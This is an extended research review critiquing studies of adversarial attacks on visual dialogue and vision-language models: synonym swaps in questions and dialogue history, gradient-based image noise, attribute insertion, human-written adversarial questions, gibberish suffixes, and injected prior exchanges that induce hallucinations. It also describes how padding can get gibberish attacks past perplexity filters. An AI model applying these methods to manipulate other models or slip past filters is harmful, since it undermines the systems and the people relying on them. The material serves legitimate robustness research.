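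Part of the increase follows from how Yu and Rieser defined success. The program keeps a change only if it lowers the correct answer's probability, and when that answer is ranked first, lowering its probability usually spreads probability more evenly across the answers. A comparison with random changes to the history would show how much of the increase is due to this selection. Yu and Rieser report such a comparison for questions but not for the history.

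On MCA-I-H, 44.9% of the changes fell in the caption, and Yu and Rieser infer that the caption is the most informative part of the history. In the paper's table, 30.8% fell in the user's questions and 24.3% in the system's answers, but the text reverses these two figures.

However, the caption also contains the most words that the program can change. At the first question, the caption is the entire history. Later rounds add earlier questions, which consist largely of stop words, and answers, which average only 2.9 words in Das and colleagues' data. A fairer comparison would divide each share by the number of replaceable words.

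### Redundant information or a shortcut

Yu and Rieser attribute their results to redundancy. The caption and earlier answers repeat some of what the image shows, so a model can use them to recover information that an attack on the question has damaged. For example, if an earlier answer mentioned shops, a model that handles the word "retailers" badly might still connect the question to those shops.

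Earlier research had suggested that history hardly mattered. Massiceti and colleagues matched questions directly with answers using canonical correlation analysis, which finds projections that maximize the correlation between paired items. Their method used neither the image nor the dialogue and took two seconds to train, yet on average it ranked the human's answer about as high as the best neural models did. Its recall at 10 was much worse, at 58.1% against 71.7% for the strongest model in their comparison, so the image and dialogue were of some use. Agarwal and colleagues found almost no gain in NDCG from adding history to their image model before fine-tuning (59.9 without history, 60.3 with it in MCA-I-H).

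These findings are compatible with redundancy, because a backup source adds little while the original is intact. When Agarwal and colleagues removed the caption from the history of their fine-tuned MCA-I-H, NDCG fell only from 72.2 to 71.6. Yu and Rieser could have tested for redundancy directly by removing the caption and checking whether the attack on the question then causes a larger drop, but they did not try this.

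For some questions, the dialogue history is the main source of information. On the 97 questions for which Agarwal and colleagues' crowd workers asked for the dialogue, recall at 1 was about 42% for MCA-I and 48% for MCA-I-H.

The P1 model's result is harder to reconcile with the claim that history makes models robust. Yu and Rieser list P1 as having only the image, yet it loses 10.9% under BERT-Attack, the same as MCA-I-VGH and less than four models that have history. If the label is right, a model can be about as robust without history as with it, and MCA-I's fragility must have another cause.

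P1 may be wrongly labelled as a model without history, though. Qi and colleagues designed it to stop the history from influencing the answer directly, while still allowing it to clarify words such as "it" and "those". They removed the history from the final vector that the model uses to choose an answer and left most other parts unchanged. In two of their four base models they also stopped the history from guiding attention over the image, but in the other two it could still affect which regions received weight. Yu and Rieser do not name the base model they used. If it was one of the two that kept this guidance, P1 belongs with the models that have both image and history, and the case for history would rest on the comparison with MCA-I, the only remaining model in the study without history.

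Even there, the more robust model, MCA-I-H, differs in size as well as history. It is considerably larger because Agarwal and colleagues built it by duplicating the network that handles the image and giving the copy the history.

Work by Qi and colleagues suggests that history could stabilise answers simply by biasing models towards what was said earlier. They found that models with a direct route from the history tend to favour answers that are about as long as the earlier ones, and answers that repeat words from the dialogue. One such model ranked candidates containing "sink" highly because the word had come up before, although it was irrelevant to the current question. When "yes" appeared in the history but the correct answer was "no", "yes" ranked 4.8 on average with the direct route and 6.6 without it.

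A habit of this kind can look like robustness. If a model answers "Yes" to "Are any of them stores?" mainly because the previous answers were "Yes", it will probably give the same answer to "Are any of them retailers?". The attack then fails, and the model scores well even though its answer depended little on the question. Similarly, Yu and Rieser suggest that P1+P2 is slightly less robust than P1 because P1's robustness may have come from the bias that the second principle removes.

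The difference between the recall and NDCG results is consistent with this suspicion. Under BERT-Attack, the relative drop in recall at 1 is almost twice as large for MCA-I as for MCA-I-H, but the drops in NDCG are much closer, at 10.7% for MCA-I and 8.4% for MCA-I-H. Recall at 1 requires the exact candidate that the human chose, and the earlier answers show whether that person tends to write "yes" or "yes, it is". Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from matching the person's phrasing. MCA-I-H still has the smaller drop in NDCG, so the history probably helps with content too, but by less than the recall figures suggest.

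### Later tests of dialogue history

Most questions can be answered without the dialogue history, so attacks on the history are unlikely to do damage across the whole dataset. In *The Dialog Must Go On*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2022) therefore attacked the history only for the 97 questions that need it. They compared two models with the same architecture. The teacher learned from the 1.2 million question-answer pairs in the original dataset, and the student learned from those plus 11.7 million pairs that the teacher and a question-writing model had generated for images from the web.

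Their coreference attack finds the words in the history that refer to something mentioned in the current question and replaces them with the nearest synonym in TextFooler's embedding table. It does not search for the replacement that does the most harm, so it is a mild attack. Their second attack hides a random share of the words in the history and has BERT fill the gaps. The figures are NDCG scores:

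| Model | No attack | Coreference attack | 10% of words replaced | 40% of words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 56.6 | 52.6 | 54.7 | 45.0 |
| Student | 59.3 | 55.4 | 57.3 | 48.0 |

When the answer depends on the dialogue, even a mild attack on it lowers the score by about four points. The student loses almost exactly as much as the teacher, 3.9 points against 4.0 for synonyms and 11.3 against 11.5 for the heaviest random replacement, although Kang and colleagues present it as more robust. The extra training raised the score by about the same amount before and after the attack. With only 97 questions, a gap of one or two points is weak evidence. An intermediate version of the student scored 56.9 with no attack, lower than the versions trained before and after it.

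Training made a much larger difference to attacks on the image. Kang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, a white-box attack that shifts every number in the image features $v$ by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that makes the model's errors worse. Because several answers can be right, they weighted each candidate $a_c$ by its relevance $r_c$:

$$v' = v + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{c=1}^{100} r_c \, \nabla_v \mathcal{L}(a_c)\Big),$$

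where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the quantity that training minimises. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the strongest setting, NDCG on the full validation set was 21.6 for the teacher and 45.4 for the student. The student scored 65.5 without an attack. An attacker who can compute these gradients can do far more harm through the image than the synonym attack did through the dialogue, although the two tests used different questions and very different levels of access.

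In a March 2024 conference paper, *Evaluation of the Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based Visual Dialog System*, Yu, Cheng and Chu of Kyoto University reported the opposite pattern for an early system based on a large language model. They tested BLIP-2, which passes an image encoder's output to a language model, here one with 2.7 billion parameters. They did not train BLIP-2 on visual dialogue. NDCG rose from 13.9 to 16.8 when they applied the coreference attack to the history. Even the strongest image noise lowered it only from 13.9 to 13.5.

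Yu and colleagues suggest that the synonyms helped the language model fill in the meaning of the dialogue. Their example makes this hard to believe, since the attack turned "how many are adults?" and "1 adults" into "how many are grownup?" and "1 grownup". A simpler explanation is that the system was too weak for the test. Before any attack, it ranked the human's answer first for 15.9% of questions and outside the top ten for 77%, so its performance had little room to fall, and a gain of three points could reflect chance changes in poor rankings. Current assistants also process the image and the dialogue together, but they use earlier turns far more capably, which can both protect them and lead them into errors.

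## Whether people notice the changed question

An attack program records a success whenever the model's top answer changes, even if the altered question has a different correct answer. To find out how often that happens, Yu and Rieser had three paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rate each of 198 altered questions. They describe the 198 as a random sample, but BERT-Attack succeeded against MCA-I-H exactly 198 times at the default similarity threshold, so the workers probably saw every success from that run.

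### What the workers rated

| Task | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the meaning of the old and new questions, without the image | 1 (completely different) to 4 (exactly the same) | 3.564 |
| Make the same comparison with the image | 1 to 4 | 3.518 |
| Rate the grammar and fluency of the new question | 1 (not understandable) to 5 (perfect) | 4.429 |
| Say whether the original answer is correct or reasonable for the new question | Yes, no or unsure | Yes for 86.4% of questions, no for 8.1%, unsure for 5.5% |

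The earlier version of Yu and Rieser's paper prints the full instructions for the meaning task, which gave an example for each score. "Stores" and "retailers" illustrated a 3, a slight difference in meaning. Changing "dog" to "dogs" illustrated a 2, because the effect depends on how many dogs there are. A 4 was meant for little besides spelling variants such as "color" and "colour". The workers gave 4s more freely than that, since spelling variants made up about 35% of the pairs but an average of 3.564 requires at least 56% of the ratings to be 4s.

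The percentages in the last row come from a majority vote among the three workers. Counting each vote gives 82.0% yes, 9.6% no and 8.4% unsure. Yu and Rieser call the majority vote more conservative, but here it makes the attack look better because it discards single dissenting votes. They don't report how often the three workers agreed or which countries they came from. The instructions for this task refer only to the picture. If the workers didn't see the earlier dialogue, they had to guess what "them" meant in a question like "Are any of them retailers?".

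### The fireplace and the furnace

A substitution can look less acceptable with the image than in the text alone. One of the attacks changed "Is the fireplace lit?" to "Is the furnace lit?". Workers who saw only the two questions rated their similarity of meaning at 2.33 on average. With the image, which shows a living room, the average was 1.67. The two words are fairly close in meaning, since both name something that burns fuel to give heat, but "fireplace" refers to something in the pictured room and "furnace" does not.

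The example is weak evidence by itself. With three workers per question, the two averages correspond to totals of 7 and 5 points, so a single score two points lower could account for the whole difference. Among 198 questions, a few differences that large would be likely even if the image had no effect.

Across all the questions, the image lowered the average rating by only 0.046 on a scale that spans three points, equivalent to about 27 of the 594 ratings falling by one point. Yu and Rieser report only averages, without any measure of spread, so it is hard to tell whether the difference is more than noise. They describe the effect as relatively small and expect a test designed around visual context to show a larger one.

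A small average difference could come from a large effect on a few questions. No picture could change the relation between "color" and "colour", and including such pairs makes the average difference smaller. If about 14 of the 198 questions had dropped as much as the fireplace question and the rest had stayed the same, the overall difference would have been 0.046. Publishing the change for each question would show whether this happened.

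### A third of the changes are British or American variants

Yu and Rieser also sorted the successful attacks by hand into five types. The examples for near synonyms and for singular and plural are from elsewhere in their paper.

| Type of change | Example | Share of attacks | Grammar score (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| British and American English | "color" to "colour" | 34.9% | 4.923 |
| Synonyms and near synonyms | "large" to "big" | 34.3% | 4.417 |
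| Singular and plural | "faces" to "face" | 19.7% | 3.974 |
| Comparatives and superlatives | "great" to "greater" | 4.0% | 4.208 |
| Others, such as part of speech or tense | "sunny" to "sun" | 7.1% | 3.452 |

The largest group is hardly an attack in the ordinary sense. Someone in London who asks "What colour is the plane?" is not trying to deceive anyone, and there is nothing for a reader to notice. The model's sensitivity to these changes is still a fault, since users will trigger it by writing as they normally do. A developer could probably fix much of it by converting all questions to one spelling before the model receives them, but not all of it, because the earlier version of the paper also lists "bathroom" and "restroom" as a British and American pair.

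These variants also raise the average scores. Without them, the average grammar score falls from 4.43 to about 4.17. If every pair with such a variant received a 4 for meaning, the remaining pairs averaged about 3.33 for meaning without the image.

Plural changes are small, but they can still cause problems. They score below 4 for grammar, probably because the program changes the noun but not the verb. They can also change the question's meaning. "Is the dog brown?" implies that there is one dog, while "Are the dogs brown?" is about all of them.

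### Correcting the success rate

BERT-Attack succeeded on 198 of 2,064 questions, or 9.6%. If only the questions that kept their answer count, the rate becomes

$$\frac{198}{2064} \times 0.864 \approx 8.3\%,$$

or about 171 questions. Counting the "unsure" cases as valid too would raise it to 8.8%, and using the individual votes instead of the majority would lower it to 7.9%. So invalid questions inflate the published rate, but not by much.

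The calculation assumes that the 198 rated questions are the 198 successes, or at least represent them fairly, and that two out of three workers are a reliable guide to the correct answer. It also assumes that the stored answers to the original questions were right, which Yu and Rieser didn't ask workers to check. If the workers would have rejected some of those answers too, part of the loss comes from errors in the dataset and 8.3% is too low. But the workers only had to find the answer "reasonable", a lenient test that could make 8.3% too high.

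Removing the 69 British and American variants has a larger effect, leaving 129 successes, or 6.3% of all questions. If all 69 kept their answer, which seems likely, about 102 of the other 129 did too, or 4.9% of all questions. On that assumption, roughly one in five of those 129 changes altered the correct answer or left people unsure about it.

Even these figures may include harmless cases. The workers checked whether the old answer still fitted, but the model's new answer may fit too, as when it changes from "No pets or people" to "No".

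### Comparing two sentences and noticing a change

Yu and Rieser conclude that people do not notice most of these attacks, but they write in the introduction that evaluators can identify an attack from its context. The study tested neither claim, because the workers never had to say whether they suspected a change.

Seeing two sentences side by side can make a change more or less noticeable than it would be in use. The comparison draws attention to the changed word, so a worker may object to a difference that a normal reader would miss. But a worker who has just read "fireplace" also knows what "furnace" is supposed to mean, whereas a developer reading logged conversations would see only a strange question next to a picture of a living room.

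*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* comes closer to the developer's position. Its 378 participants read short film and service reviews one at a time and said whether a person had written each text or a computer had altered it. Nobody saw both versions of the same text in this part. Participants suspected a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked texts and 21.4% of the untouched ones. They labelled the sentiment correctly for 71.9% of attacked texts and 88.8% of the originals.

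Preserving the correct label did not keep people from noticing an attack. With TextFooler, participants labelled 85.9% of the attacked texts correctly, not significantly different from the originals, but they suspected that 61.5% of the attacked texts had been altered. By analogy, we can infer little from the 86.4% in Yu and Rieser's study about how many questions would look odd to a reader.

The 60.3% probably doesn't carry over to visual dialogue. The participants knew that some texts were altered, which may be why they suspected a fifth of the originals. The reviews, at up to 50 words, were also longer than the questions, and suspicion rose with the amount of text changed, so a question with one new word offers fewer clues. Nobody seems to have tested this for visual dialogue by mixing altered and original questions, showing each with its picture and dialogue, and asking readers which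 ones look wrong.

The study reports that grammar errors did not make people more suspicious, but this may be a misreading of its data. Participants were asked whether the text respects grammar rules, and the analysis seems to treat "yes" as a report of errors. If "yes" instead means that the text is grammatical, participants suspected 73.0% of the attacked texts that they found ungrammatical and 44.6% of those that they found grammatical. This reading would also explain why BERT-Attack's texts supposedly contained errors least often, even though people most often said that the attack had added some. If this reading is right, the low grammar scores for plural changes suggest that readers would notice these changes.

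An automatic grammar checker is a poor replacement for human readers. Participants who compared the two versions said the attack had introduced errors in 40.6% of cases, while the grammar checker LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of the attacked texts.

The wording of the question also affects the ratings. Morris and colleagues advise against asking whether two texts are similar, since people may say yes because only a few words differ. They recommend asking whether the change preserves the meaning. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues asked this about substitutions from four attacks on news items and service reviews, with the changed word highlighted in an 11-word fragment. On a scale from 1 to 7, TextFooler's substitutions averaged 3.47 and BERT-Attack's 2.55. Yu and Rieser asked how similar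 the meanings are, which is somewhere between the two wordings.

From these ratings, Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96% to 99% of the attacks are invalid. The estimate is this high largely because they treat an attack as valid only if every substitution in it is valid. If each substitution is valid with probability $p$, an attack with $i$ substitutions is valid with probability of about $p^i$. For TextFooler, $p$ was 0.24, which gives 24% for one substitution and 1.4% for three. Most altered questions in visual dialogue contain one substitution, so the estimate doesn't apply to them directly. Yu and Rieser also used a stricter sentence threshold for BERT-Attack (0.5 instead of 0.2), and many of their substitutions are spelling variants.

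*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) had people rate pairs of identical texts as a control. Any score below the maximum on these pairs shows how much ratings vary when the texts are the same. A control like this would make it easier to judge whether a drop of 0.046 is meaningful.

### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so newer studies often have a language model decide whether an altered text is valid. To check the judge, researchers compare its decisions with people's, usually with Cohen's kappa,

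$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two judges agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, rewrote multiple-choice exam questions and used GPT-4.1-Mini to check that each rewrite was equivalent to the original. The model's agreement with two human annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.735 and 0.629. It accepted every pair that the annotators accepted, but one annotator rejected 23% of the pairs it accepted and the other rejected 32%. A judge like this counts too many invalid attacks as successes. Liang and colleagues report almost no equivalence errors in their final attacks, but they measured this with the same model that had filtered the candidates, so the result was nearly guaranteed.

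Another model judge agreed with people about as well. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) tested reworded questions about a supplied document, and two people checked 150 examples. The model judge's kappa was 0.680 with one person and 0.639 with the other. An attack counted only if the judge found that the rewording preserved the question's meaning. Even with this requirement, attacks on five commercial models from 2025 succeeded in 10% to 70% of cases, with the highest rates for documents made to contradict common knowledge.

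The correction can be far larger than the one for Yu and Rieser's questions when an attacker can rewrite whole sentences. Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, studied false claims that a language model had reworded to get past an automatic fact-checker. Some rewrites replaced the false detail with the true one, so the fact-checker was right to change its verdict. For one set of rewrites, which removed or weakened details, the success rate fell from 41.07% to 2.13% once invalid rewrites no longer counted. A filter based on sentence similarity would have lowered it only to 40.27%. In another set, the rate fell only from 57.10% to 51.66% once invalid rewrites no longer counted.

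Cen and colleagues also found that checking a rewrite part by part is more accurate than judging the whole claim directly. Their program breaks the original claim into subject, relation, object and details such as dates, then checks that the rewrite still implies each part. On 400 pairs labelled by two experts, it was right 87.5% of the time, compared with 69.5% for judging the whole claim, which mostly erred by accepting invalid rewrites. The experts had a kappa of 0.84 before discussing their disagreements, so people can judge fairly consistently whether a rewrite still makes the original claim.

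The judge can also perform the original task. *LBA* (2026) reports how often GPT-4o still labels an attacked text correctly. This resembles Yu and Rieser's answer task, but a wrong label is ambiguous, because the attack may have changed the text's meaning or fooled GPT-4o as well.

For questions about images, a judge would also need to see the picture. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) tests models on rewordings written by a language model that was instructed to keep the question equivalent. A judge given only the original question and its rewording could compare "fireplace" with "furnace", but couldn't see that the picture shows a living room.

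## Using the image to choose the words

BERT-Attack replaced "fireplace" with "furnace" in a question about a living room because it didn't use the picture. A program that does could choose words that suit the picture, which should make the changed text look more natural. Ramshetty, Verma and Kumar (2023), in *Cross-Modal Attribute Insertions for Assessing the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Learning*, built a program that adds adjectives for things in the picture rather than replacing words, so "girl on a chair" becomes "little girl on a wooden chair". They tested it on captions and statements, not on questions.

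### How the program picks an adjective

An object detector first lists the objects in the image and gives each one an attribute, such as a colour, size or material. The program then looks for the objects' names in the text. If the detector has found a chair and the text contains "chair", the program puts a blank in front of that word. If none of the names appear, the program accepts a noun from the text whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with one of the names.

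BERT, the masked language model behind BERT-Attack, proposes words for the blank. The program keeps the three most probable ones, leaving out stop words and words that already occur within three positions of the blank. It gives each candidate $w_i$ the score

$$S_{w_i} = \lambda_1 p_i + \lambda_2 s_i + \lambda_3 d_i.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that BERT assigns to the word, $s_i$ is the similarity between the word and the detected attribute, and $d_i$ is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the CLIP embeddings of the image and of the text with the word inserted. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with captions so that matching pairs get similar embeddings. The program rescales $p$, $s$ and $d$ so that each adds up to 1 over the three candidates. Ramshetty and colleagues set the weights $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ to 1, 5 and 5. The candidate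 with the highest score fills the blank, and the program moves on to the next one.

The last two terms can conflict because similarity to the attribute favours words that describe the object, while CLIP distance favours words that make the text a worse match for the image. The ideal word for the attacker fits the picture but lowers the text's CLIP similarity to it.

Suppose the caption is "A girl sits on a chair" and the detector has labelled the chair "wooden". The numbers in this example are invented.

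| Candidate | $p$ | Similarity to "wooden" | $s$ | CLIP distance | $d$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wooden | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.326 | 4.48 |
| plastic | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.344 | 3.42 |
| small | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.330 | 3.10 |

The score for "wooden" is $0.35 + 5 \times 0.50 + 5 \times 0.326 = 4.48$, so the caption becomes "A girl sits on a wooden chair". The CLIP distances have a weight of 5, but they are so close together that they hardly affect the result. They would determine the choice of word if the similarities to the attribute were nearly equal.

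The program can also insert a false word, because it uses the detected attribute only to choose among BERT's three proposals. If BERT had proposed "metal" instead of "wooden", the program would probably have chosen "metal" or "plastic", because other materials tend to be closer to "wooden" than "small" is. Colours are likely to cause the same problem, since "black" may well be the candidate most similar to "red".

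### What the insertions did to two models

The test assumes that adding true detail to a text should not make it a worse match for the image. If someone searches for a driver beside a car and then adds that the car is red, a photograph that fits both searches should rank at least as high as before. Similarly, if an image shows that a statement is true, adding accurate adjectives should not make the statement contradict the image.

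This is reasonable, though it may not always hold for a search engine. CLIP ranks images by degree of similarity. If it instead classified each image as fitting the query or not, an accurate detail could only eliminate competitors. With ranking, a photograph with a large red car in the foreground might fairly overtake the correct one, whose red car is small and half hidden.

In the first test, CLIP ranked photographs from the MSCOCO dataset for each of 25,010 captions. In the second, the METER model classified 17,859 image-statement pairs from the SNLI-VE dataset by whether the image supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall. CLARE is an attack that uses a language model to replace, insert and merge words without using the image.

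| Change to the text | Mean reciprocal rank, CLIP | F1, METER | New words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.632 | 0.791 | – |
| Random deletion of words | 0.581 | 0.740 | 0 |
| CLARE | 0.567 | 0.618 | 0.98 |
| Attribute insertion | 0.536 | 0.625 | 1.66 |

Attribute insertion lowered mean reciprocal rank by 15% in relative terms and F1 by 21%. In one example, the correct image fell from rank 104 to rank 506. Deleting random words did more than half as much damage to retrieval, so CLIP's rankings are also sensitive to much cruder changes.

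On retrieval, attribute insertion had an advantage over CLARE because Ramshetty and colleagues used the same version of CLIP to choose the words and to rank the images, so the attack worked directly with the similarity score that determined the ranking. METER is a fairer test because it is a different model, although its image encoder also comes from CLIP. CLARE hurt METER's performance slightly more than attribute insertion did, but it also changed the statements more. The average cosine similarity between the old and new statements was 0.80 for CLARE and 0.87 for attribute insertion. A larger change to a statement is more likely to change its correct label, so some of METER's apparent errors may be correct answers.

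### Whether the added details are true

Ramshetty and colleagues also ran the retrieval test using only one term of the score at a time, and with that term reversed. The results give some idea of what causes the drop.

| How the program chose among BERT's three candidates | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| No insertion | 0.632 |
| Full score | 0.536 |
| Most similar to the detected attribute | 0.593 |
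| Least similar to the detected attribute | 0.588 |
| Largest CLIP distance from the image | 0.499 |
| Smallest CLIP distance from the image | 0.672 |

Choosing a new word that resembled the detected attribute, rather than one that didn't, made almost no difference. This fits poorly with the claim that CLIP fails on accurate details, because words chosen to be unlike the attribute should be less accurate and do more harm. Perhaps BERT's three candidates seldom differ much in accuracy, or similarity to the attribute is a poor measure of accuracy.

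CLIP distance strongly affected retrieval. When the program chose the word that CLIP scored as the best match, retrieval was better than with the original caption, as the assumption about true details predicts. When it chose the worst match, retrieval fell further than with the full score. Both results are expected when the same model chooses the words and ranks the images. They don't show whether the harmful words were true, since a false adjective can easily increase the distance. Retrieval also got worse with more candidates, and mean reciprocal rank fell to 0.476 when BERT proposed ten words instead of three.

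The METER result has a similar weakness. The assumption rules out a change from "supports" to "contradicts", but F1 falls with every change away from the stored label. If the program adds "old" before "chair" and the picture doesn't make the chair's age clear, "leaves it open" is a sensible new answer but still counts as an error. A better estimate would have people check each added word against the image and would count only the failures on accurate text.

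The human ratings suggest that glaring mistakes were uncommon. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated the quality of image captions from 1 to 5. The average was 4.07 for 50 altered captions and 4.12 for 50 unaltered ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the reported standard deviations describe variation between captions, a true difference of more than about 0.2 points is also unlikely. In a direct comparison on 100 images, most of the five workers preferred the caption from attribute insertion for 63% of the images and the one from CLARE for 26%. One of CLARE's mistakes was describing a table as round when it was not.

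But a rating of overall quality doesn't test a single adjective closely, since a worker might give a 4 to a fluent caption with one doubtful detail. The workers also didn't say whether they suspected a program had changed the text.

Attribute insertion was 14.8 times as fast as CLARE on the captions and 9.4 times as fast on the statements. These figures exclude object detection, but that took less than an hour, compared with about three hours for the insertions, so attribute insertion would still be much faster if detection were included.

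### Why questions are different

Ramshetty and colleagues describe their method as suitable for any task, but the assumption behind their test does not hold for questions, because adding an accurate detail to a question can change the correct answer. If a photograph shows three cars and one of them is red, the answer to "How many cars are there?" is three, while the answer to "How many red cars are there?" is one. A model that changes its answer when "red" is added is therefore correct.

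Adding an adjective is less likely to change the answer when the noun refers to one particular object. If the picture shows one girl, "What is the girl holding?" and "What is the little girl holding?" have the same answer. If there are two girls, the adjective might make the question clearer. An attacker would therefore have to work out which nouns refer to a single thing, or have people check whether the original answer is still correct.

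Visual dialogue also has fewer places to add an adjective. Captions name the main objects in a scene, but follow-up questions often refer to them with pronouns. In "Are any of them stores?", the program can attach an attribute only to "stores", and the resulting question, "Are any of them large stores?", could change the correct answer from yes to no.

### Questions that people wrote to fool a model

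Before these automatic insertions, two research groups had paid people to look at an image and write questions that a model would get wrong. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) had workers type questions about an image to a live model, the winner of a 2020 competition. The workers could stop once the model gave a wrong answer or after at least ten attempts. Other workers then checked that the answer was wrong and that the image was necessary and sufficient to answer the question. Ten people then answered each remaining question. Of 75,669 questions, 28,522 (37.7%) drew a wrong answer from the model and passed the check. Finding one took about five attempts and four minutes on average.

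Many of the questions are about details that a quick look would miss. One image shows a cat wearing a tie with four cartoon drawings on it. Three models correctly answered that the cat does not look happy, but when asked how many cartoon drawings were on the tie, two of them answered one and the third answered two. The answer is a number for 42% of the questions in the test set, compared with 12% in VQA v2, the standard dataset at the time.

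Sheng and colleagues counted an answer as fully correct if at least three of the ten people had given it. People scored 91.2%. The best model, one of the few that could read text in images, scored 33.5%. Most of the other models that use both image and question scored between 25% and 29%, about the same as always giving the most common answer for the question type (27.4%).

The model the workers had been trying to fool scored 10.3%. A copy with the same architecture, trained from a different random starting point, scored 26.6%. The first score is therefore so low partly because the questions were selected for being ones that particular model got wrong. But the copy still scored far below its 71.4% on VQA v2, so most of the difficulty carried over to other models.

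The second group tried to fix the weakness through training. Li, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial VQA*, collected questions in three rounds and retrained the models on the earlier questions before each new round. Retraining hardly slowed the question writers, who made 1.6 attempts per image on average in both the first and third rounds. Training UNITER-L, one of the attacked models, on questions from all three rounds raised its score on new questions only from 20.6% to 24.8%. By comparison, it scored about 74% on VQA v2.

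Li, Lei and colleagues also compared the human writers with programs that attack existing questions. TextFooler, the synonym program, lowered a model's accuracy from 69.1% to 67.8%, a relative drop of about 2%, and needed about 40 attempts per question. In the human-written set, 38% of questions led to verified errors. Yu and Rieser found a much larger relative drop of 13.8% for one of their visual dialogue models, although the models, questions and scoring all differ. Li, Lei and colleagues also noticed that a synonym can fail to match the picture, as when a program replaces "window" with "skylights".

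People had an easier task than TextFooler, however, because they could ask about anything in the image, while the program had to keep the meaning of a given question. A question about the drawings on a tie may reveal that the model cannot count small objects, and there is no reason to think a different wording would have helped. Most of these questions therefore measure missing abilities. To show that the wording caused an error, the writers would also have needed an equivalent question that the model answered correctly.

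Later models do better on these questions, but in published results they still score well below their level on VQA v2. *FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues, 2025) tested PaliGemma, a small open model from Google (3 billion parameters), on 10,000 questions from the set of Sheng and colleagues. PaliGemma scored 30.5% without further training and 49.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on VQA v2. The best of several fine-tuning methods reached 51.0%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 86.3% on VQA v2 itself.

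Image resolution may explain part of that difference. PaliGemma received images of 224 by 224 pixels, while the people who wrote the questions had a magnifying tool. The brand name on a television or the drawings on a tie could easily disappear at that size, and then even a perfect model would have to guess.

Nobody seems to have published results on either 2021 set for the leading models of 2026. *NaturalBench* (2024) is a similar, later benchmark whose questions about ordinary photographs do not target any particular model. Each question comes with two images that have different answers, so a model cannot do well by using the question alone. Human annotators removed faulty items. People scored above 90%, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was more than 50% behind. Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4o, so this gap is weak evidence of how current assistants would perform.

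### Text that works with only one image

An attacker who does not need the question to sound natural can have a program search for any string of characters that produces a chosen answer. This string is often a jumble of unrelated words and fragments added to the end of an ordinary question. The image matters here too, because the program usually searches with one fixed picture. Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *GhostPrompt* that text attacks tuned this way tend to depend on that picture and often fail with others.

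Zeng and colleagues tested strings meant to make a model give a set reply regardless of the photograph. For the reply "too late", which a model is unlikely to give by chance, eight other attack methods succeeded in 30% to 42% of cases on MiniGPT-4, an open model from 2023. Their own text, which they had tuned to withstand changes to the image, succeeded in 58%. When they simply tuned text on more pictures, the success rate levelled off at a relatively low value, even with 1,000 pictures.

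This is indirect evidence that success depends on the image, because a generally better search method could also raise the success rate. A more direct test would compare how often the same string works with the picture used to tune it and with new pictures. The advantage was also much smaller on LLaVA-1.5, another open model from 2023, where the new text succeeded in 34% of cases and the other methods in 21% to 30%. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that performance on commercial models is still limited.

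Natural substitutions may depend less on a particular picture. An attacker can change "color" to "colour" in questions about any photograph. But Yu and Rieser paired each attacked question with its own image, so we don't know how often a successful replacement such as "retailers" would also work with a different street scene.

The jumbled strings are much easier to detect than a synonym or an extra adjective. Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. Perplexity was above 3,000 for most of the attacks that used the model's internals to choose individual tokens, and between 25 and 41 for attacks that produced readable text. A filter that rejected improbable text cut the success rate of one of the jumbled attacks to 6% but barely affected the readable ones. Jumbled text could still get past the filter if it was padded with ordinary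 sentences, which lowered its perplexity. The padding restored much of the success of the text tuned to withstand changes to the image.

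## Earlier dialogue that leads a model to a wrong answer

The attacks on dialogue history described so far swap words in the existing conversation. An attacker can also leave the history unchanged and add an exchange before asking the question. Park, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Dialogue Hallucination for Large Vision Language Models via Adversarial Instruction Tuning*, give an example in which the added exchange mentions a red drink. The next question asks for the colour of a person's hair, which is black, and the model answers "red". Both questions are ordinary, and the model answers the hair question correctly when it is asked alone.

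Park and colleagues call this a dialogue hallucination. If $f$ is the model, $I$ the image, $H$ the earlier dialogue and $Q$ the current question, then

$$f(I, Q) = A \quad \text{and} \quad f(I, H, Q) = \tilde{A},$$

where $A$ is faithful to the image and $\tilde{A}$ is not. The definition compares two answers from the same model, so a question that the model would have got wrong anyway doesn't count. It also doesn't require the earlier dialogue to contain anything false.

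Attacking through earlier dialogue avoids much of the trouble with replacing words by synonyms. The question stays the same, so its correct answer nearly always does too, and the attacker needs no similarity threshold to prevent substitutions such as "furnace" for "fireplace". The exceptions are questions whose meaning depends on the dialogue. After an exchange about a red drink, "What colour is it?" refers to the drink, so "red" is the correct answer.

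The wrong answer is sometimes a word from the earlier exchange, as in the hair example, but not always. In another example, a user asks why a styrofoam egg carton looks different from a typical one, and the model replies that the design is eco-friendly. When the user then asks whether the carton is made of wood or styrofoam, the model answers wood, presumably because wood is associated with being eco-friendly.

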